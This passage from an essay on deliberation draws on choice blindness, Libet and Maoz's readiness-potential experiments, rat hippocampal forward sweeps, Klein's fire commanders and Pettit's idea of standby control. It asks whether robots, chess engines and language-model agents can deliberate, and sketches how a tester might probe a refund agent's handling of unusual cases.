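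People also miss swaps when they choose by taste or smell. In a later test with food and drink, they detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. But nobody in these experiments had to live with the result, and someone who had spent a month choosing a flat would surely notice if the agent gave her the keys to a different one.

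### What Libet's signal precedes

A famous experiment by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet in the 1980s seemed to cast doubt on deliberation more directly. According to *Decoding time from space*, a review of the clock he used, participants watched a rotating pointer, moved a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and reported where the pointer had been when they became aware of intending to move. A slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began about 300 milliseconds or more before the moment they reported. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding. If that were true of all choices, thinking beforehand would have no effect on what people chose.

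But Libet's participants had nothing to deliberate about. *The performance of mind* points out that they had already consciously decided to move, and only the exact moment was open. *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area* gives the example of asking someone walking to a morning meeting when she decided to put her left foot forward. She might say that it was when she woke up and decided not to call in sick. In Bratman's terms, her intention to go to work had settled the matter, and she could take each step without further deliberation.

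In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice in the same people. In each trial, participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks of trials, the key decided which charity would get $1,000. In others, the choice didn't matter, because both charities would get $500 either way. The screen and the movements were the same in both kinds of block.

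The 18 people whose data the researchers analysed seemed to deliberate when their choice mattered. They took 2.3 seconds on average to make these choices, compared with one second for the arbitrary ones. They took longer when they had earlier rated the two charities about equally. When their ratings were far apart, 99% of the time they gave the $1,000 to the charity they had rated higher. In the arbitrary trials, their choices matched their ratings about half the time, as expected by chance.

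The readiness potential appeared clearly before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no reliable sign of it before the deliberate choices, the ones that mattered. In the last second before the key press, the signal sloped downward significantly in 14 of the 18 people for arbitrary choices and in five for deliberate ones. The longer time people took over deliberate choices does not seem to explain this, because the difference remained when the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices with her slower arbitrary ones. A separate signal linked to preparing one particular hand was the same in both conditions, so people were still getting ready to move before deliberate choices.

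Maoz and colleagues explain the result with an earlier group's model. Activity in part of the brain drifts up and down at random, and when nothing else settles the matter, the person moves once the drift reaches a threshold. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Because this selects only stretches that ended at the threshold, the average shows a steady build-up even if no decision was under way. When $1,000 is at stake, the value of each charity drives the choice instead, through another part of the model. The random drift can then be at any level when the person presses the key, so averaging produces almost no build-up.

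One statistical test in the experiment left open whether a weak readiness potential preceded the deliberate choices, and Maoz and colleagues allow that it may have been much reduced rather than absent. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* describes the evidence for random drift as so far indirect. The experiment also did not measure when participants became aware of their decisions, so it does not show that the choices about the $1,000 began consciously, and other brain activity must have preceded them. But it does undermine the step from a finding about when people flick their wrists to a claim about how they choose between charities. Language models require the same care, because a probe that predicts a tool call from the start may be useless on an arithmetic problem.

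### Rats at a fork

There is also direct evidence that brains run through options. In the 1930s, psychologists noticed that a rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks one way, then the other, before it runs. They called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to try out the paths without taking them.

Decades later, researchers found a way to track what happens in the brain during the pause. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can usually work out where a rat is. Researchers in David Redish's laboratory found that when a rat paused to decide, the place these cells represented moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. It moved ahead of the rat much more than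 behind it, which suggests that the rat was not just recalling where it had been.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a faster and more regular pattern. Their rats ran up the middle arm of a W-shaped maze and then had to turn left or right. As the rats approached the fork, their place cells alternated between representing the two paths in a rhythm of eight cycles a second, so both paths could be represented within a quarter of a second.

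This is much closer to McCarthy's mechanism than a frog snapping at a fly, but representing two paths does not amount to choosing between them. Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures* mentions studies showing that the forward sweeps also carry information about where goals or rewards are, which a comparison would need. But Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the rapid switching did not appear to directly control which way the rats went, although it became stronger near the fork.

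With an artificial network, researchers would next change the representation of one path and see whether the choice changed. The interventions in the rat studies are cruder. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, damaged the hippocampus in some rats and then kept changing which place held the reward. These rats chose less accurately than the undamaged rats. But the damage may also have made them forget where the reward was last time, so the result doesn't show that they chose badly because they couldn't look ahead.

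The timing of the pauses is better evidence that they are related to deciding. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) reports that rats look back and forth early in learning, stop once they know the maze well, and may start again if the experimenter changes the task. The forward sweeps also fade as the choice becomes a habit, and the same transition appeared in the researchers' simulation of a rat in a T-shaped maze. An efficient deliberator would behave this way, because looking ahead is wasted effort when it cannot change the choice.

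People do something similar. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, participants moved through a virtual environment and accepted or skipped a series of offers. They paused longer, turned further and changed direction more when an offer was barely worth taking or when they acted against their usual preferences.

If the sweeps are part of a comparison, then comparing options requires neither language nor a theory of reasons, as Hobbes thought when he wrote that beasts deliberate. Pettit would say that the rat still lacks the ability to ask whether the cheese is a good reason to turn left. But a critic cannot show that machines don't compare options by pointing to an ability that only people have.

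### The first plan that works

When the psychologist Gary Klein set out in the 1980s to learn how experienced fire commanders compare options under pressure, they told him that they mostly don't. One insisted that he could not remember ever making a decision. Klein and his colleagues went through difficult incidents with them in detail and found that a commander would typically recognise a fire as a familiar type, and a plan that suited it would come to mind. He would imagine carrying it out, and he would adjust the plan or think of another only if he foresaw a serious problem. Otherwise, he gave the order.

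In one of Klein's cases, a woman had fallen from a road bridge onto the metal supports of a sign. The officer in charge of the rescue imagined lifting her in a harness, but saw that it would strain her back. He rejected the idea and imagined other methods one at a time, without asking which was best, until he came to a ladder belt, which he thought would work.

These findings depend on what commanders remembered, and the stocking study gives some reason to doubt such memories. But people who invent an account of their own thinking tend to give the one that sounds right, and most people would expect a good commander to say he had weighed several plans. That makes it hard to see why so many would wrongly report that they hadn't.

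Klein's commanders predicted what a plan would lead to and were ready to reject it because of that prediction, like an ape in McCarthy's lever experiment that checks only one side. They never did what decision theory describes, which is to calculate a value for each option and take the highest. It would be odd to deny that the officer at the bridge deliberated, so deliberation apparently doesn't require considering two options at once. But a commander who gave an order as soon as he saw smoke, without imagining anything, could hardly be said to have deliberated.

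### Deliberation on standby

Most of what people do involves even less thought than that. A nurse who has given thousands of injections checks the label each time without considering whether to. Pettit answers that deliberation can control what people do without taking place, because it is on standby. Habit guides the nurse as long as all goes well, but if the label looks wrong, she will stop and think.

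A driving instructor with her own brake pedal has this sort of control over a lesson. Even if she never touches the pedal, she partly controls the car because she is watching the road and would brake if the learner missed a red light. If she fell asleep and the learner happened to make no mistakes, the drive would look the same from outside, but she would have had no control over it. Standby control therefore depends on what *would* happen if something went wrong.

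The experiment with swapped photographs shows that people often miss errors that should make them deliberate, since they usually didn't notice they were holding the wrong face. The stockings experiment shows that people who deliberate only when something seems wrong can't correct errors that seem fine to them. The position of the best-looking pair never struck anyone as a problem, so even an attentive shopper would have had no reason to think again.

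A machine with standby control needs a fast routine, a way to detect when the routine is going wrong, and a process of comparison that can then take over. Suppose the delivery robot takes the lift by default. If the lift hasn't come after two minutes, the robot starts its planner, which works out how long the stairs and the goods lift would take and picks the faster. If a second fixed rule sent it up the stairs instead, it would have a backup plan but no deliberation on standby. *An Improved Dyna-Q Algorithm Inspired by the Forward Prediction Mechanism* adapts the rats' forward search to path planning for a mobile robot.

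In chess, Leela's network could play by itself and use the engine's search only when necessary. A programmer could have the search start whenever the network's estimates of who will win favour a different move from the one it is about to play. This rule would start a search in nearly all of the puzzles where the network finds the correct move and then abandons it. But the network would have to evaluate the position after every legal move, and the rule might also start searches in many positions where there was nothing to correct.

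These alarms respond only to the kinds of trouble their designer thought of. Suppose the lift arrives on time, but two paramedics with a stretcher are also waiting for it. The robot's timer hasn't run out, so it drives in. A hospital porter who had been thinking about her lunch would step back. Nobody had to give her a rule about stretchers, because she can recognise that the patient's need counts against getting in. So standby control still requires a deliberator to treat reasons as reasons. A person doesn't have to do this every time she acts, but her alarm has to respond to reasons.

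A language model may make a better alarm than a timer, since it has learned from texts about stretchers and many other things. Developers could let the refund agent handle ordinary requests without written reasoning and have it stop to think when something in the file seems wrong. A tester could then include a message from a customer who is returning an unopened phone a month late because the person she bought it for has died. The agent's instructions don't mention bereavement. If the agent breaks off its routine, considers an exception and makes one, the tester can change the message so that the customer merely forgot to return the phone, and see whether the agent still makes the exception.

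The tester should also add details that don't matter, such as a different phone colour. An agent that stops to think about those too is like a driving instructor who brakes at every corner. Passing both tests over a wide range of cases would be good evidence that an agent has standby control, though not that it cares about the customer.

### What human failings can excuse

If people invent reasons and act without comparing options, that excuses machines only from requirements that hardly anyone could meet. One such requirement is that deliberators always know what moved them. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study would fail it, as would most other people on most days, so a critic who applies it to a language model has to explain why people are exempt.

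But a machine can share a fault with people without sharing their abilities. A tired interpreter and someone who knows no Portuguese may mistranslate the same sentence, but we know the interpreter speaks the language because she gets so many other sentences right. Similarly, we have evidence apart from people's explanations that their choices often follow what they value. In 99% of the easy cases, Maoz's participants gave the money to the charity they had rated higher, but they did not do so when the choice made no difference. People's mistakes about stockings cannot provide that kind of evidence for a machine. It has to come from the machine's own choices, and from whether and how they change when the facts do.
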